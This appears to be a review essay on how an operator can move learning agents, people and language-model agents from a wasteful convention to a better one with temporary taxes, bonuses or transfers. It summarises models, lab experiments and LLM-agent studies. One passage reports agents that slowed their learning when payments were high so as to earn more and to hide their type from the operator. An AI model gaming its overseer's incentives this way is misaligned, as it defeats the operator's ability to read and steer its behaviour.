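Leonardos, Sakos and colleagues (2020), in *Catastrophe by Design in Population Games*, prove that a temporary proportional tax can move a large population out of a wasteful technology without favouring either technology. Their agents use Q-learning, which means that each agent keeps a running estimate of what each action earns and chooses between actions by logit response to those estimates. Each technology earns its users more as more agents adopt it, but the wasteful one carries an extra cost γ. Payoffs are scaled so that everyone earns 1 when all use the efficient technology and 1 − γ when all use the wasteful one.

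The mechanism raises the noise level past a critical value, holds it there until the population settles, and then returns it to zero. At the critical value, the resting point near the wasteful technology merges with the tipping point and both disappear. In the paper's illustration, the wasteful technology's share drops from 69% to 15% there. Once the noise is gone, the population completes the move to the efficient technology by itself.

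This result depends on the efficient technology being both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, a condition that the game of Old and New does not meet. In the model, the efficient technology's tipping threshold is (1 − γ)/2, which is always below 50%, so a population choosing almost at random would already have enough users to tip. For Old and New, the threshold is 60%. If two agents on New earned 6 each instead of 4, the threshold would be 43%, and with β = 2 a temporary tax of more than about 57% would move the group to New for good.

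Leonardos and colleagues also show that the mechanism still works under bounded disturbances to the learning rule, and that it works for stronger network effects than those in the main model. The critical noise level is lower when the cost difference γ is larger. None of these extensions covers a target that is payoff-dominant but not risk-dominant.

The size of the tax needed depends on how noisy the agents already are, which the paper obscures by starting from zero noise. A tax multiplies existing noise, so it has no effect on agents with none, who keep choosing the action with the higher payoff however little of it they keep after tax. The 69% and 15% in the illustration correspond to a γ of about 0.04 and a critical noise level of about 0.43. Agents with a noise level of 0.1 would need a tax of about 77% to reach that critical level. An operator that can set its agents' exploration rate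 directly could raise it instead of taxing them.

The model also gives agents more information than many learning programs get. At every step, each agent updates its estimates of both technologies, including the one it did not use. A program that learns only from actions it has tried would respond more slowly, so the operator would have to keep the tax longer.

### Taxing agents at different rates

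The idea of moving players to a better equilibrium by imposing and then removing taxes appears earlier in Wolpert, Harré and colleagues' *Hysteresis effects of changing parameters of noncooperative games* (2018), a physics-inspired analysis of two-player games. They derive the logit rule from the principle of maximum entropy, which selects the least informative distribution of choices consistent with what is known about a player's earnings. They give each player its own noise level and note that a proportional tax on one player has the same effect on choices as making that player noisier.

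Wolpert and colleagues calculate the logit equilibria and the players' expected earnings for each pair of tax rates. The results form a folded surface when plotted, with more than one equilibrium at some pairs of rates. To move the players from one fold to another, the operator changes the rates slowly enough for them to stay at equilibrium, then restores the original rates. In some games, the operator can choose a path on which every small step benefits both players, so they would agree to each one. In others, one player loses at first. Wolpert and colleagues suggest compensating that player with a bond, which both players repay once they have reached the better equilibrium.

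They also compare three ways of choosing the next change in rates. Under "anarchy", each player sets its own rate. Under "socialism", a regulator maximises the sum of the players' earnings, and under "market", the players bargain. Anarchy did worst from every starting point they tried. Bargaining did better than the regulator when near-term earnings counted for much more than later ones, and worse otherwise. These results are calculated for particular games. They have not been tested in an experiment, and the paper gives no general condition on payoffs under which they hold.

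Yang, Piliouras and Basanta (2018), in *Bifurcation Mechanism Design*, give a general condition for moving two Q-learning players, each with two actions, to the better of two equilibria. They assume that both equilibria are strict and that the better one gives the highest total payoff of any outcome. Changing the players' noise levels one after the other can then bring them to the better equilibrium, unless both players would lose at least as much by deviating alone from the worse equilibrium as by deviating alone from the better one.

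Old and New fall under the exception. Either player loses 3 by switching away from Old while the other stays, and 2 by switching away from New. Separate tax rates don't help, for the same reason that a uniform tax doesn't.

Taxing players at different rates helps when they prefer different equilibria. In an example from Yang and colleagues, player 1 earns 10 at the better equilibrium and 5 at the worse one, while player 2 earns 2 and 4. Both earn nothing if they fail to coordinate. The players start near the worse equilibrium, with player 2 already paying a 50% tax. The operator raises player 1's tax from zero to 80% and then returns it to zero. Player 1 ends up taking the action of the better equilibrium 99.7% of the time.

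Reaching the better equilibrium requires a tax on player 2 of more than about 31%. If player 1 chose completely at random, player 2 would prefer the action of the worse equilibrium. With a 50% tax, player 2 would follow that preference only loosely and still take the other action about 38% of the time. That is more than the one time in three player 1 needs to prefer the better equilibrium, so player 1 moves there as its own tax comes down. Without the tax on player 2, player 2 would take that action only about 27% of the time, and player 1 would return to the worse equilibrium.

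In the published example, player 2's tax stays at 50% to the end, so the intervention is only partly temporary. The general procedure in the proof also removes that tax, but only after removing player 1's. To set the rates and their order, the operator must know what each player stands to lose at each equilibrium.

Yang and colleagues also describe taxes that the operator never removes. In some games, the outcome with the highest total payoff is not an equilibrium. The operator can hold the players at a point that is better than any equilibrium of the untaxed game by keeping one player's choices noisy. In one example, the best equilibrium has a total payoff of about 1, and making one player choose at random raises the total to about 1.5. The players would leave this point if the tax ended, because it depends on the noise.

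### When the operator doesn't know how agents learn

All the results so far assume logit response. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026) make the much weaker assumption that agents are no-regret learners. An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned over a series of rounds by always playing the best single strategy, given what the others did. A no-regret learner's average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Many standard algorithms have this property, and the operator needs to know only a limit on how fast total regret can grow.

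For simultaneous-move games, their scheme adds a small bonus α to the guarantee against moving alone that Monderer and Tennenholtz analysed. If the game's payoffs range from 0 to 1, an agent that plays the target action receives an extra α if everyone else plays it too, and an extra 1 + α if anyone does not. The target action is then better by at least α whatever the others do, so a no-regret learner plays it more and more often. Once the other agents do the same, the guarantee rarely pays out. α can be smaller when the operator plans for more rounds.

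If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the average payment falls at least as fast as T^(−1/4), so halving its upper limit takes 16 times as many rounds. For two agents whose total regret is at most √T, the theorem limits the average payment to 0.18 a round after a million rounds, or nearly 180,000 in total per agent. This is a worst case, so the actual cost may be much lower.

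Zhang and colleagues also prove that no fixed total budget is enough to guarantee that agents settle on the better action. Suppose two agents can coordinate on a worse or a better action, and the operator has a budget B. For the first B² rounds, the agents play any equilibrium of the game with payments included. After that, they both take the worse action whenever it is still an equilibrium under the current payments. Otherwise, they choose actions that cost the operator more than 0.5 in that round. The budget runs out after at most 2B such rounds. The agents then take the worse action in every later round, and their total regret stays within the permitted limit.

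This is consistent with the calculation above, in which a bonus of 2 moved a group to New for 1.2 points per agent and the operator never paid again, because the two results concern different agents. Logit agents respond to current payoffs, so a group that is mostly on New stays there when the bonus ends. The no-regret condition doesn't determine which convention agents follow. If they all return to Old together when payments stop, Old is the best response to what the others are doing, and no agent has any regret. The theorem has to allow for such agents.

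Logit agents with a fixed noise level are not no-regret learners. On New at η = 0.5, each keeps losing about 0.04 points a round through its mistakes. A finite budget can therefore be enough when the operator knows that its agents adjust gradually to current payoffs. If it knows only that they are no-regret learners, it should plan to keep paying at a declining rate.

Payments are also harder to design when agents act in turn and the operator sees only the moves they actually make. Zhang and colleagues describe a version of the stag hunt in which play ends as soon as someone chooses hare. An agent willing to hunt stag may never get the chance to show it, so the operator can seldom reward it for moving alone. With n players, the payment in those rare cases must exceed n/2. No fixed cap on payments per round is enough for every such game. If the cap can rise with the number of rounds, steering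 is possible again, but halving the limit on the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, rather than 16 times as many.

### Learning about the agents while paying them

The operator may not know the game either. *Steering No-Regret Agents in MFGs under Model Uncertainty* (2025) studies very large populations in which the operator knows neither the agents' own rewards nor how their actions change the state of the system. It has to pay agents to try actions that reveal both while moving them towards the target. For a class of no-regret agents, the paper proves that the extra cost, compared with a payment scheme that makes the target an equilibrium, grows more slowly than the number of rounds. If the target is already an equilibrium, as New is, that scheme should cost little or nothing.

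In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) study the opposite case, in which the operator knows the game but not how the agents learn. The agents update using only their current policy and current rewards. The operator has a finite list of possible learning rules that includes the true one. It trains a payment strategy on simulations of agents following each rule, then has one attempt with the real agents.

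The test used a stag hunt with a tipping threshold of 67%. The agents learned at an average rate of either 0.7 or 1.0, and the operator didn't know which. Each attempt lasted 500 steps, and the results are averages over 25 starting policies.

| Payment strategy | Success with slow learners | Cost | Success with fast learners | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designed for slow learners | 99% | 10.6 | 100% | 8.2 |
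| Designed for fast learners | 13% | 7.6 | 100% | 5.6 |
| Infers the learning rate during the attempt | 87% | 10.5 | 99% | 6.1 |

Overestimating the agents' learning rate was much worse than underestimating it. An operator that designed for fast learners usually failed if they were slow, while one that designed for slow learners paid about 50% more than necessary if they were fast. An operator that inferred the rate avoided most of the extra cost but still failed in 13% of attempts with slow learners.

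Agents can also make their behavior hard to interpret. In another experiment, some of ten agents slowed their learning when payments were high, which could earn them more in total. Small payments did not reveal these agents, because below a certain payment they behaved like the others. A strategy trained to distinguish the types identified them almost perfectly within 30 steps, while randomly varying the payments took more than 300. The agents in this game earned only the operator's payments, so the game had no convention that could last without them.

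Huang and colleagues prove that the operator can steer a broad family of such learners from any starting policy that gives every action some probability, if it has enough time and can pay enough. The time needed depends on how long a convention has been settled. In the learning rule used for the stag hunt, each update multiplies the odds of an action by a factor that depends on its advantage. While a group sits on Old, New earns about 3 less, so its odds shrink at every step. To restore the original odds, a bonus s has to last about 3/(s − 3) times as long as the group has been settled. A bonus of 6 has to last about as long as the group has been settled, and a bonus of 3.3 about ten times as long. Logit agents with constant noise don't have this problem, because they never stop trying New.

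The stag-hunt tests apply payments from the first step and measure the agents' policy at the last step, so they do not cover how agents leave a long-settled convention or what happens after payments end. But the theory of this learning rule predicts that agents close to the stag equilibrium would stay there.

### Switching off a learned planner

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) trained a planner, itself a learning program, to give two learners rewards and punishments of up to 3 points, then withdrew these payments. The planner predicts how a change in payments will affect the learners' next update, and adjusts the payments to raise the learners' total earnings from the original game.

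The researchers tested the prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a game called Chicken. In all three, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. In the stag hunt, an agent does better by cooperating if the other cooperates more than half the time. In Chicken, each agent wants to defect if the other cooperates and to cooperate if the other defects. The learning agents started with a 25% chance of cooperating. After 4,000 episodes, the researchers switched the planner off and ran another 4,000. The table gives the average probability of mutual cooperation over ten runs.

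| Game | Without a planner | With the planner | 4,000 episodes after switching it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |

Cooperation lasted in the stag hunt, where it is an equilibrium, and collapsed in the prisoner's dilemma, where it isn't. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium in Chicken either, so the 53.8% probably reflects a decline that was still under way. The average payoffs fit this reading, since they are what one would expect if one learner still cooperated almost always and the other about half the time, on the way to an equilibrium where one cooperates and the other defects.

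The stag-hunt result is good evidence that learning agents can keep a convention after the payments that established it stop. It doesn't show that the planner could have broken a settled convention, because the planner was active from the first episode. The learners began by cooperating 25% of the time, which was below the 50% threshold but far from settled. After 4,000 episodes without a planner, each would cooperate less than 1% of the time. Under the learning rule in these experiments, a given reward would then change their behaviour about 30 times more slowly at first than it does at 25%.

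In the prisoner's dilemma, the planner also learned to reward cooperation at first and, once defection had become rare, to punish defection instead, which by then took fewer points. Its rewards and punishments fell towards zero, although it had to remain ready to punish. Averaged over all episodes, they came to 0.77 points a round in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.45 in the stag hunt.

Baumann and colleagues also tested a planner that could only move points from one learner to the other. Mutual cooperation in the stag hunt fell to 69% on average, with a standard deviation of 45 points, which suggests that about seven runs in ten succeeded and the rest failed completely. The researchers suggest that redistribution is a poor fit for this game because it can't make mutual cooperation more attractive or mutual defection less so, but it can still make cooperation the better choice whatever the other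 learner does. If the planner takes t points from a defector and gives them to the cooperator it met, cooperation gains t relative to defection in either case. A transfer of more than 1 point would be enough, and the planner was allowed up to 3. The failures therefore seem to come from how the planner learned.

The same transfer works for Old and New. Whenever an agent on Old meets an agent on New, the operator moves t points from the first to the second. An agent on New gains t(1 − p) on average and an agent on Old loses tp, so the average payoff of New rises by t relative to that of Old. For logit agents at η = 0.5, a temporary transfer of more than 1.40 therefore moves the group to New, as the bonus does, but at no cost to the operator.

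## Laboratory groups whose incentives changed after they had settled

Few experiments with artificial agents let a convention settle, change the incentives and then remove the change. Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner, but it had been running from the first episode. Economists have come closer in experiments with people, though people are not a model of artificial agents. They read the rules, guess how others will interpret them and care about fairness, so a change in incentives can affect them in ways that have little to do with its size.

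### A higher bonus for groups stuck at low effort

Brandts and Cooper (2004), in *A Change Would Do You Good*, studied fixed groups of four students who played a weakest-link game, in which the member who works least determines what the group produces, for 30 rounds. In each round, every member chose to work 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 hours. A member earned 200 points, minus 5 for each hour of their own work, plus a bonus for each hour worked by whoever worked least. Any of the five choices is an equilibrium if all four members make it, and everyone earns the most when all choose 40 hours.

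The bonus was 6 for the first ten rounds. A member who went from 0 to 10 hours lost 50 points if anyone stayed at 0, and gained 10 if all the others did the same. By round 10, the fewest hours chosen by any member was zero in 45 of 58 groups. The experimenters then raised the bonus to 8, 10 or 14 for most groups and left it at 6 for the rest. Members knew that the new rate would last ten rounds, but not what would follow.

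Of the 38 stuck groups that got a raise, 15 had all four members working 40 hours by round 20, and 11 still had at least one member working zero hours. The second column below shows how sure a member must be that all three others will move up before it pays to join them.

| New bonus | Confidence needed | Stuck groups | All at 40 hours by round 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 10 | 63% or 50% | 14 | 8 (57%) |
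| 14 | 36% | 24 | 7 (29%) |

At the original bonus of 6, the required confidence was 83%. The working paper gives 45% for a bonus of 14, but its payoff table implies 36%. Where the bonus stayed at 6, announcing a new block raised individual effort for a few rounds but left the average minimum flat, so a fresh start alone was not enough.

Larger raises did no better than small ones. They may even have done worse, but the statistical evidence for that is weak and there were few groups. Brandts and Cooper reached the same conclusion about large and small raises in their 2006 article.

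Part of the explanation is how the bonus worked. In the game of Old and New, a bonus above 3 makes it worthwhile for an agent to leave Old even if no one else does. Here the bonus depended on the group's minimum, so a member who alone raised their effort to 10 hours lost 50 points whatever the bonus rate. A bonus of this kind cannot end the low-effort equilibrium and can only make members more willing to risk working more in the hope that the others will too.

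Brandts and Cooper think the raise worked mainly as a signal, because everyone learned of it at the same moment and had reason to expect the others to change their behavior. Nearly all members increased their hours immediately, but many went up only to 10 or 20. The group's minimum in round 20 averaged 16 hours where just one member had immediately added at least 20 hours, and 30 where all four had. This relationship narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

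Recovery was somewhat harder when the raise came later. Groups that had spent 20 rounds at the low bonus responded at first much like those that had spent ten, but the members who moved up gave up sooner when others didn't follow. The difference was statistically significant only under the less conservative of two methods.

### What remained after the bonus ended

In ten groups, the bonus went from 6 to 14 and back to 6. Eight of them had a minimum above zero when the higher bonus ended, and four of those eight kept their level. In two of these four, the minimum never fell. In the other two, somebody cut their hours, but the rest kept theirs the same and the minimum recovered. The remaining four groups declined because other members responded to the first cut by cutting their own hours.

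By comparison, nine of the ten groups that kept the bonus of 14 had the same minimum in round 29 as in round 20. Removing the bonus entirely therefore did some damage, although average effort stayed well above its level before the raise. Cutting the bonus from 14 to 10 did no damage, and the average minimum rose.

The payoffs help explain why a partial cut was safer. When all four members are at 40 hours and the bonus is 6, a member who drops to 30 loses only 10 points, but each of the others loses 60. Staying at 40 therefore pays only if a member is at least 83% sure that nobody else will drop to 30. With a bonus of 10, being 50% sure is enough. High effort is an equilibrium at both bonuses, but at the original bonus of 6, one member's doubt about the others can be enough to end it.

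Hamman, Rick and Weber (2007), in *Solving coordination failure with “all-or-none” group-level incentives*, found much less persistence. They too let groups reach the inefficient equilibrium of a weakest-link game, then temporarily introduced flat rewards or penalties. These incentives were substantial or nominal, and covered either the most efficient outcome alone or several outcomes. All of them improved coordination while they lasted, but groups tended to return to the inefficient outcome once the incentives ended.

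The two studies' results are closer than they first appear, since only half the improved groups in Brandts and Cooper's experiment kept their level after the bonus was fully withdrawn. The incentives also differed in form, so it is too early to attribute the better result to the size of the bonus or to the way it rose with every hour. An operator of a system with weakest-link payoffs should expect some groups to fall back once an incentive is removed.

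### A norm that became costly

In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied larger groups, in which a majority can change a convention without everyone's help. They ran 54 experimental societies, most with 20 members. Members met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everybody earned more from blue, and every society settled on it. Members then began to earn more from green, one at a time and in random order, until all of them did. Everyone knew how this process worked.

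When two members chose different colours, both paid a penalty, and the one whose colour was rarer in the society paid more. Members who switched early therefore bore most of the cost. If b is the benefit of choosing one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty, the tipping threshold is 0.5 − 0.5b/p. The researchers ran six societies in each of nine conditions.

| Condition | Tipping threshold | Societies that moved to green |
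|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from green | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Members choose the penalty | about 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on which colour members prefer | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about typical preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller societies | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback on others' choices | 43% | 1 of 6 |

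The baseline result suggests that an operator may need to offer more than the smallest bonus that makes New risk-dominant. At a threshold of 43%, green was already risk-dominant, yet all six societies stayed on blue. The researchers' model predicts change when the threshold is below about 35%, and it correctly classified 23 of the 24 societies in the first four conditions. The experiment tested no fixed thresholds between 30% and 43%, so the exact cut-off depends largely on the model. In the game of Old and New, a bonus of 1.25 would lower the threshold to 35%. That bonus is not far from the 1.40 needed to move logit agents at a noise level of 0.5, although the two games differ in other ways.

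The poll changed nobody's payoffs but worked almost as well as lowering the threshold to 30%. It took place in period 14, when most members were likely to prefer green, and showed them that others were ready to move too. With faster feedback, would-be movers in most societies made fewer attempts than in the baseline. The feedback quickly showed them that nearly everyone else was still on blue.

The reward for early movers went to the four members who had spent the longest on whichever colour won. A group of early movers formed in every society, but in half of the societies too few others followed. The payment scheme described earlier, in which the operator pays agents in sequence, avoids this problem by also paying those next in line.

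Members who could set the penalty themselves raised it over time, which made change harder. Andreoni and colleagues suggest that these members wanted to avoid the costs of a transition, and that some were reacting to penalties they had just suffered. The benefit of green was permanent, so the experiment did not test whether a society would stay on green after a temporary subsidy.

### The day-care fine

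Economists often cite a field study of Israeli day-care centres as evidence that a penalty can do lasting harm. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) recorded how often parents collected their children late at ten private centres in Haifa. After four weeks, six randomly chosen centres began charging 10 shekels per child for delays of ten minutes or more. These centres dropped the fine twelve weeks later, and the researchers kept counting late pickups for another four weeks.

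| Average late arrivals per centre per week | Weeks 1–4 | Weeks 5–16 | Weeks 17–20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that fined parents in weeks 5–16 | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness at the six centres averaged 6.5 in the first week of the fine, slightly lower than the week before. It then climbed for several weeks and was about 19 just before the fine ended. Abolishing the fine made almost no difference.

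Gneezy and Rustichini explain this by what the parents learned. The parents' contracts gave a closing time but no consequence for missing it, and a parent might have feared that the centre would eventually expel the child. Parents took the small fine as a sign that nothing worse would happen. They tested this gradually and still knew it after the fine was removed.

A better-known explanation is that the fine turned lateness from an imposition on the teacher into a service that parents could buy without guilt. The price was reasonable, since babysitters charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour and parents were rarely more than half an hour late.

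Under both explanations, being late can be worthwhile for a parent whether or not others are late. The lasting change may therefore have nothing to do with a convention, even though it looks like hysteresis. Each parent may have separately learned something or come to feel differently about being late.

The result is also in dispute. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues presented the study as written scenarios to people recruited online. In their initial results, respondents expected less lateness when there was a fine, and the predicted shift in moral attitudes did not appear. This weakens the case that small fines generally backfire. It is weaker evidence about the original centres, because survey respondents can't spend several weeks finding out what they can get away with.

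A draft of the original study that Gneezy and Rustichini circulated in October 1998 includes a seventh centre with a fine, where lateness hardly changed, at about six cases a week. The published table leaves this centre out. A footnote to the published article mentions incomplete records at two centres, while the draft mentions only one. The omission made the effect look more uniform than it was, but adding the seventh centre back still leaves the average during the fine at nearly double the level before the fine, lowering it from 16.4 to 14.9.

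### What carries over to artificial agents

The case for a public, simultaneous change applies to artificial agents as well as people. An agent that would lose by moving alone has more reason to move when it knows that the others have received the same news and are likely to act on it. An operator can put the same announcement in every language-model agent's prompt, state that all the others have received it, and name the action they should move to. The operator would have to test whether the agents then expect each other to move.

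Agents that learn only from past rewards may not respond to such a signal. Brandts and Cooper simulated their experiment with agents that favour actions that earned well in the past, or would have earned well. They added some agents that could predict the other agents' choices and some that also looked one round ahead. After the bonus increased, average effort rose slightly, lost most of that gain in the next round and eventually fell below its earlier level. Tripling the share of the more sophisticated agents did not prevent this.

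Simulated players followed first movers much less than people did. Among people in stuck groups, those who were still at 0 hours in the first round after the raise averaged 14 hours in the next, while their simulated counterparts averaged under 3. The people saw all four choices after every round, so they could tell that somebody else had moved and guess why. In related work, Brandts and Cooper found that groups shown only the minimum recovered much less often. An operator should therefore make choices visible if its agents can interpret them, but simple learners need an incentive that makes moving alone worthwhile.

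The informational explanation of the day-care result could also apply to software agents. An agent that is unsure how severely the operator will respond to a violation can learn from a small fine that the response is mild, and it can keep that belief after the fine ends. An operator can reduce this risk by stating in advance what repeated violations will lead to, because an agent that already knows the full schedule of penalties learns nothing new about their severity from a small fine.

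A learner whose only motive is a numerical reward has no guilt for a fine to displace, so the guilt explanation of the day-care result can't apply to it. Language models have learned from human writing, which is full of guilt and resentment, and they might treat a charge described as a fine differently from an identical charge described as a fee. Experiments with people can't settle this, so an operator would need to give the same models the same payoffs under both descriptions and keep watching after the charge ends.

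## Reward changes in populations of language-model agents

Language-model agents settle on conventions quickly and tend to keep them. To test how these agents respond to different rewards, researchers have nearly always given each group its own rewards from the first round. Only one recent study comes close to showing what happens when rewards change after a group has settled on a convention.

### How firmly the conventions hold

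In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had 24 copies of a language model play a naming game. Two randomly drawn agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its last five interactions but wasn't told that it belonged to a group. The researchers tested three of Meta's Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Groups of every model came to agree on a single letter, within about 15 rounds for all models except Llama 2, the oldest. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement.

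The groups then kept their letter for as long as the researchers watched. To test how much pressure a convention could withstand, Ashery and colleagues filled every agent's memory with one of two letters and added committed agents that always played the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert the group ranged from 2% with Llama 3 (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% with Llama 2. Groups of Llama 3.1 agents abandoned one of the two letters without any committed agents.

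Payoffs cannot explain this range, because they were the same for both letters. Some letters became more attractive than others as the agents interacted, even when single agents with empty memories showed no preference between them. An operator that calculates a bonus from the payoff table alone could therefore set it far too high or far too low. The operator can roughly estimate a letter's attraction by running fresh groups without a bonus and counting how many settle on that letter.

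Ashery and colleagues left unequal payoffs to future work, but the bonus needed to move agents that simply compare earnings can be worked out from the payoff table. The only agent to abandon the settled letter would lose 50 points instead of gaining 100, so the operator would have to give it more than 150 points each time it used the new letter. A bonus given only for matching on the new letter would not help that agent at any size, because it would never match, and Brandts and Cooper's bonus had the same weakness.

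The short memory also makes the age of a convention irrelevant. After five interactions on the same letter, an agent's memory contains nothing else, and another thousand would not change what it sees. For the learners that Huang and colleagues studied, by contrast, a bonus has to last longer if the group has been settled for longer.

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, ran the naming game 432 times on eight networks of 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents, each connected to three others. The agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 interactions. A longer memory delayed settling in networks where any two agents were only a few links apart. In networks of tight clusters, it made groups settle sooner, but often on several letters at once. An operator of a clustered system may therefore have to move several conventions.

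The agents' choices fitted a rule called fictitious play, in which an agent estimates what its partner will do from past interactions and picks the best reply. However, the prompt came close to prescribing this rule, because it included an instruction to decide which letter was most likely to succeed given the agents' history.

If agents do follow it, a longer memory makes a bonus less effective. With two letters, an unconditional bonus of 75 points lowers the tipping threshold from 50% to 25%. An agent that remembers two interactions would then switch after meeting the new letter once, while one that remembers ten would have to meet it three times among them.

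Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) found in *Indirect tipping* that the set of available conventions can raise or lower the barrier to leaving the current one. They describe the competing conventions as equally valid, so their experiments concern committed agents rather than a change in rewards.

### A reward gradient against a control bonus

Qian (2026), in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*, tested two competing incentives in groups of 20 agents running Claude Opus 4.8. Over 18 rounds, each agent repeatedly chose one of 16 positions, numbered 0 to 15. The prompt listed the payoff of every position and the current positions of the agent's neighbours.

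Three things determined what an agent earned:

- Position k paid g × (12 − |k − 12|). This reward rose from zero at position 0 to a peak of 12g at position 12, then fell.
- Position 0, the target, paid a control bonus γ. It stands for an operator's incentive to behave well.
- Agents earned a dividend of 1 for sharing a position with neighbours.

Qian pre-registered the experiment, publishing the predictions and the rules of analysis before running it. The theory predicted that the group's average distance from the target would change smoothly, in proportion to g/γ and to how spread out the agents were. This prediction applied only if the agents stayed spread out, but they bunched together in all 72 runs, so the formal result was that the experiment could not test it.

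Each row below covers eight runs under identical conditions.

| Control bonus γ | Reward at position 12 | γ divided by that reward | Average position | Runs that ended at or near the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24 | 0.08 | 12.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 0.24 | 11.9 | 0 |
| 6 | 24 | 0.25 | 11.9 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.67 | 10.2 | 1 |
| 6 | 8.4 | 0.71 | 10.6 | 1 |
| 18 | 24 | 0.75 | 10.6 | 1 |
| 6 | 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 8 |
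| 18 | 8.4 | 2.1 | 0 | 8 |
| 18 | 3 | 6.0 | 0 | 8 |

All 20 agents chose the target in every measured round when the control bonus was larger than the highest reward elsewhere, but gathered at or near position 12 when it was much smaller. Qian describes this as a step at γ = 12g, where the target and the peak give equal rewards. The data are consistent with a step there but don't locate it precisely, because no setting had a ratio of the two rewards between 0.77 and 2.

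A step at that point also doesn't require interaction between agents, because a lone agent that read the payoffs and picked the largest number would switch at exactly γ = 12g.

The three middle rows are better evidence that the agents influenced each other. In each row, all eight groups faced the same payoffs, but one ended near the target and most of the others ended near position 12. Qian suggests that chance variation in the agents' early choices can decide where a group ends up. With γ = 2 and a peak reward of 3, one group settled around position 7, which paid about 1.75, less than either the target or the peak. This group therefore seems to have formed a wasteful convention.

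Whether such groups would stay at the target after a temporary lever is removed depends on how the dividend works. If it is one point in total, an agent on the target with γ = 6 earns 7 but could earn 8.4 by moving alone to position 12, so the target is not an equilibrium and a group should eventually drift away from it. If the dividend is one point for each of several neighbours, both positions can be equilibria and a temporary lever could have a lasting effect.

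### Adding 0.5 to one lever or taking it off the other

In an exploratory comparison, Qian started from γ = 6 and g = 0.7, where seven of eight groups had ended near position 12. Raising γ to 6.5 left all eight new groups there, while lowering g to 0.2 brought all eight to the target. Qian could not apply the pre-registered rule for judging this comparison because it required a noise estimate from groups that had stayed spread out, and there were none.

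Both parameters changed by 0.5, but lowering g changed the rewards much more than raising γ did, so it would be wrong to conclude that cutting a bad incentive works better than adding a good one. The peak, at position 12, pays 12g, so lowering g by 0.5 took 6 points off its reward, while raising γ by 0.5 added half a point at the target. Before the change, the target paid 2.4 points less than the peak. Afterwards it paid 1.9 less with the higher γ and 3.6 more with the lower g. To match the cut, the operator would have had to raise γ to 12, which Qian did not test.

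The comparison shows that an operator could raise the bonus by 8% in a small trial, see no response and wrongly conclude that the agents ignore incentives. An operator that knows the payoffs should calculate the gap it has to close, then test one change smaller than that gap and one larger.

The experiment is the work of one researcher and is limited to one model in a toy game with the payoffs written into the prompt. Each setting, including those in the exploratory comparison, used new groups that played under its payoffs from the first round, so the experiment did not test whether the levers can move a settled group.

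Two earlier attempts with a 1.5-billion-parameter model failed for different reasons. In one, with eight positions, the rewards the researcher could test were too weak to stand out from the noise. In the other, with the same 16 positions as the main experiment, the agents stayed scattered almost evenly under all nine combinations of g and γ. Qian concludes that the agents could not read the payoffs, in which case a larger bonus would not have helped.

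An operator can check for this cheaply. Before the main experiment, Qian ran groups of 12 agents for eight rounds with only one lever switched on. The agents moved to the target under the control bonus, and to the reward peak or next to it under the gradient. These runs and a test of whether agents used private information cost less than $9 in total.

### Changing the cost of helping a partner

Incentives had a more gradual effect in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*. In its main game, which has a tipping threshold of 90%, two agents each handle a case with a hidden unsafe option. An agent that chooses QUERY pays to learn the unsafe option in its partner's case and can then warn the partner. An agent that chooses LOCAL can earn 0.35 by answering a question of its own. The agents share a team reward if both cases end correctly.

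The tipping threshold is (0.35 + the cost of QUERY) divided by the team reward, and the team reward is normally 0.50. Making QUERY free lowers the threshold only from 90% to 70%. The operator would have to pay agents more than 0.10 each time they chose QUERY to make it the better choice against an even split.

The table compares the thresholds with how often three models chose QUERY, averaged over 45 episodes for each cost. GPT-5.6 Sol is from OpenAI, and the other two are from Anthropic.

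| Cost of QUERY | Tipping threshold | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 100% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 100% | 97% | 28% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 99% | 90% | 27% |
| 0.15 | 100% | 99% | 87% | 6% |
| 0.20 | none: QUERY is not an equilibrium | 78% | 53% | 1% |
| 0.30 | none | 70% | 46% | 1% |
| 0.35 | none | 44% | 36% | 1% |
| 0.40 | none | 4% | 13% | 0% |

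Sol and Opus queried much more than expected from the thresholds. Both nearly always queried at the standard cost of 0.10, and they often still queried at costs above 0.15, where QUERY is no longer an equilibrium. They began to query less than half the time at a cost of about 0.30 to 0.35, close to the cost above which a pair earns more from LOCAL.

Changing the team reward had a similar effect. With the cost at 0.10, QUERY is an equilibrium only if the team reward is at least 0.45. At 0.40, Sol still queried 90% of the time and Opus 89%. At 0.20, neither queried more than about 2% of the time. These two models behaved roughly as if each were choosing what was best for the pair.

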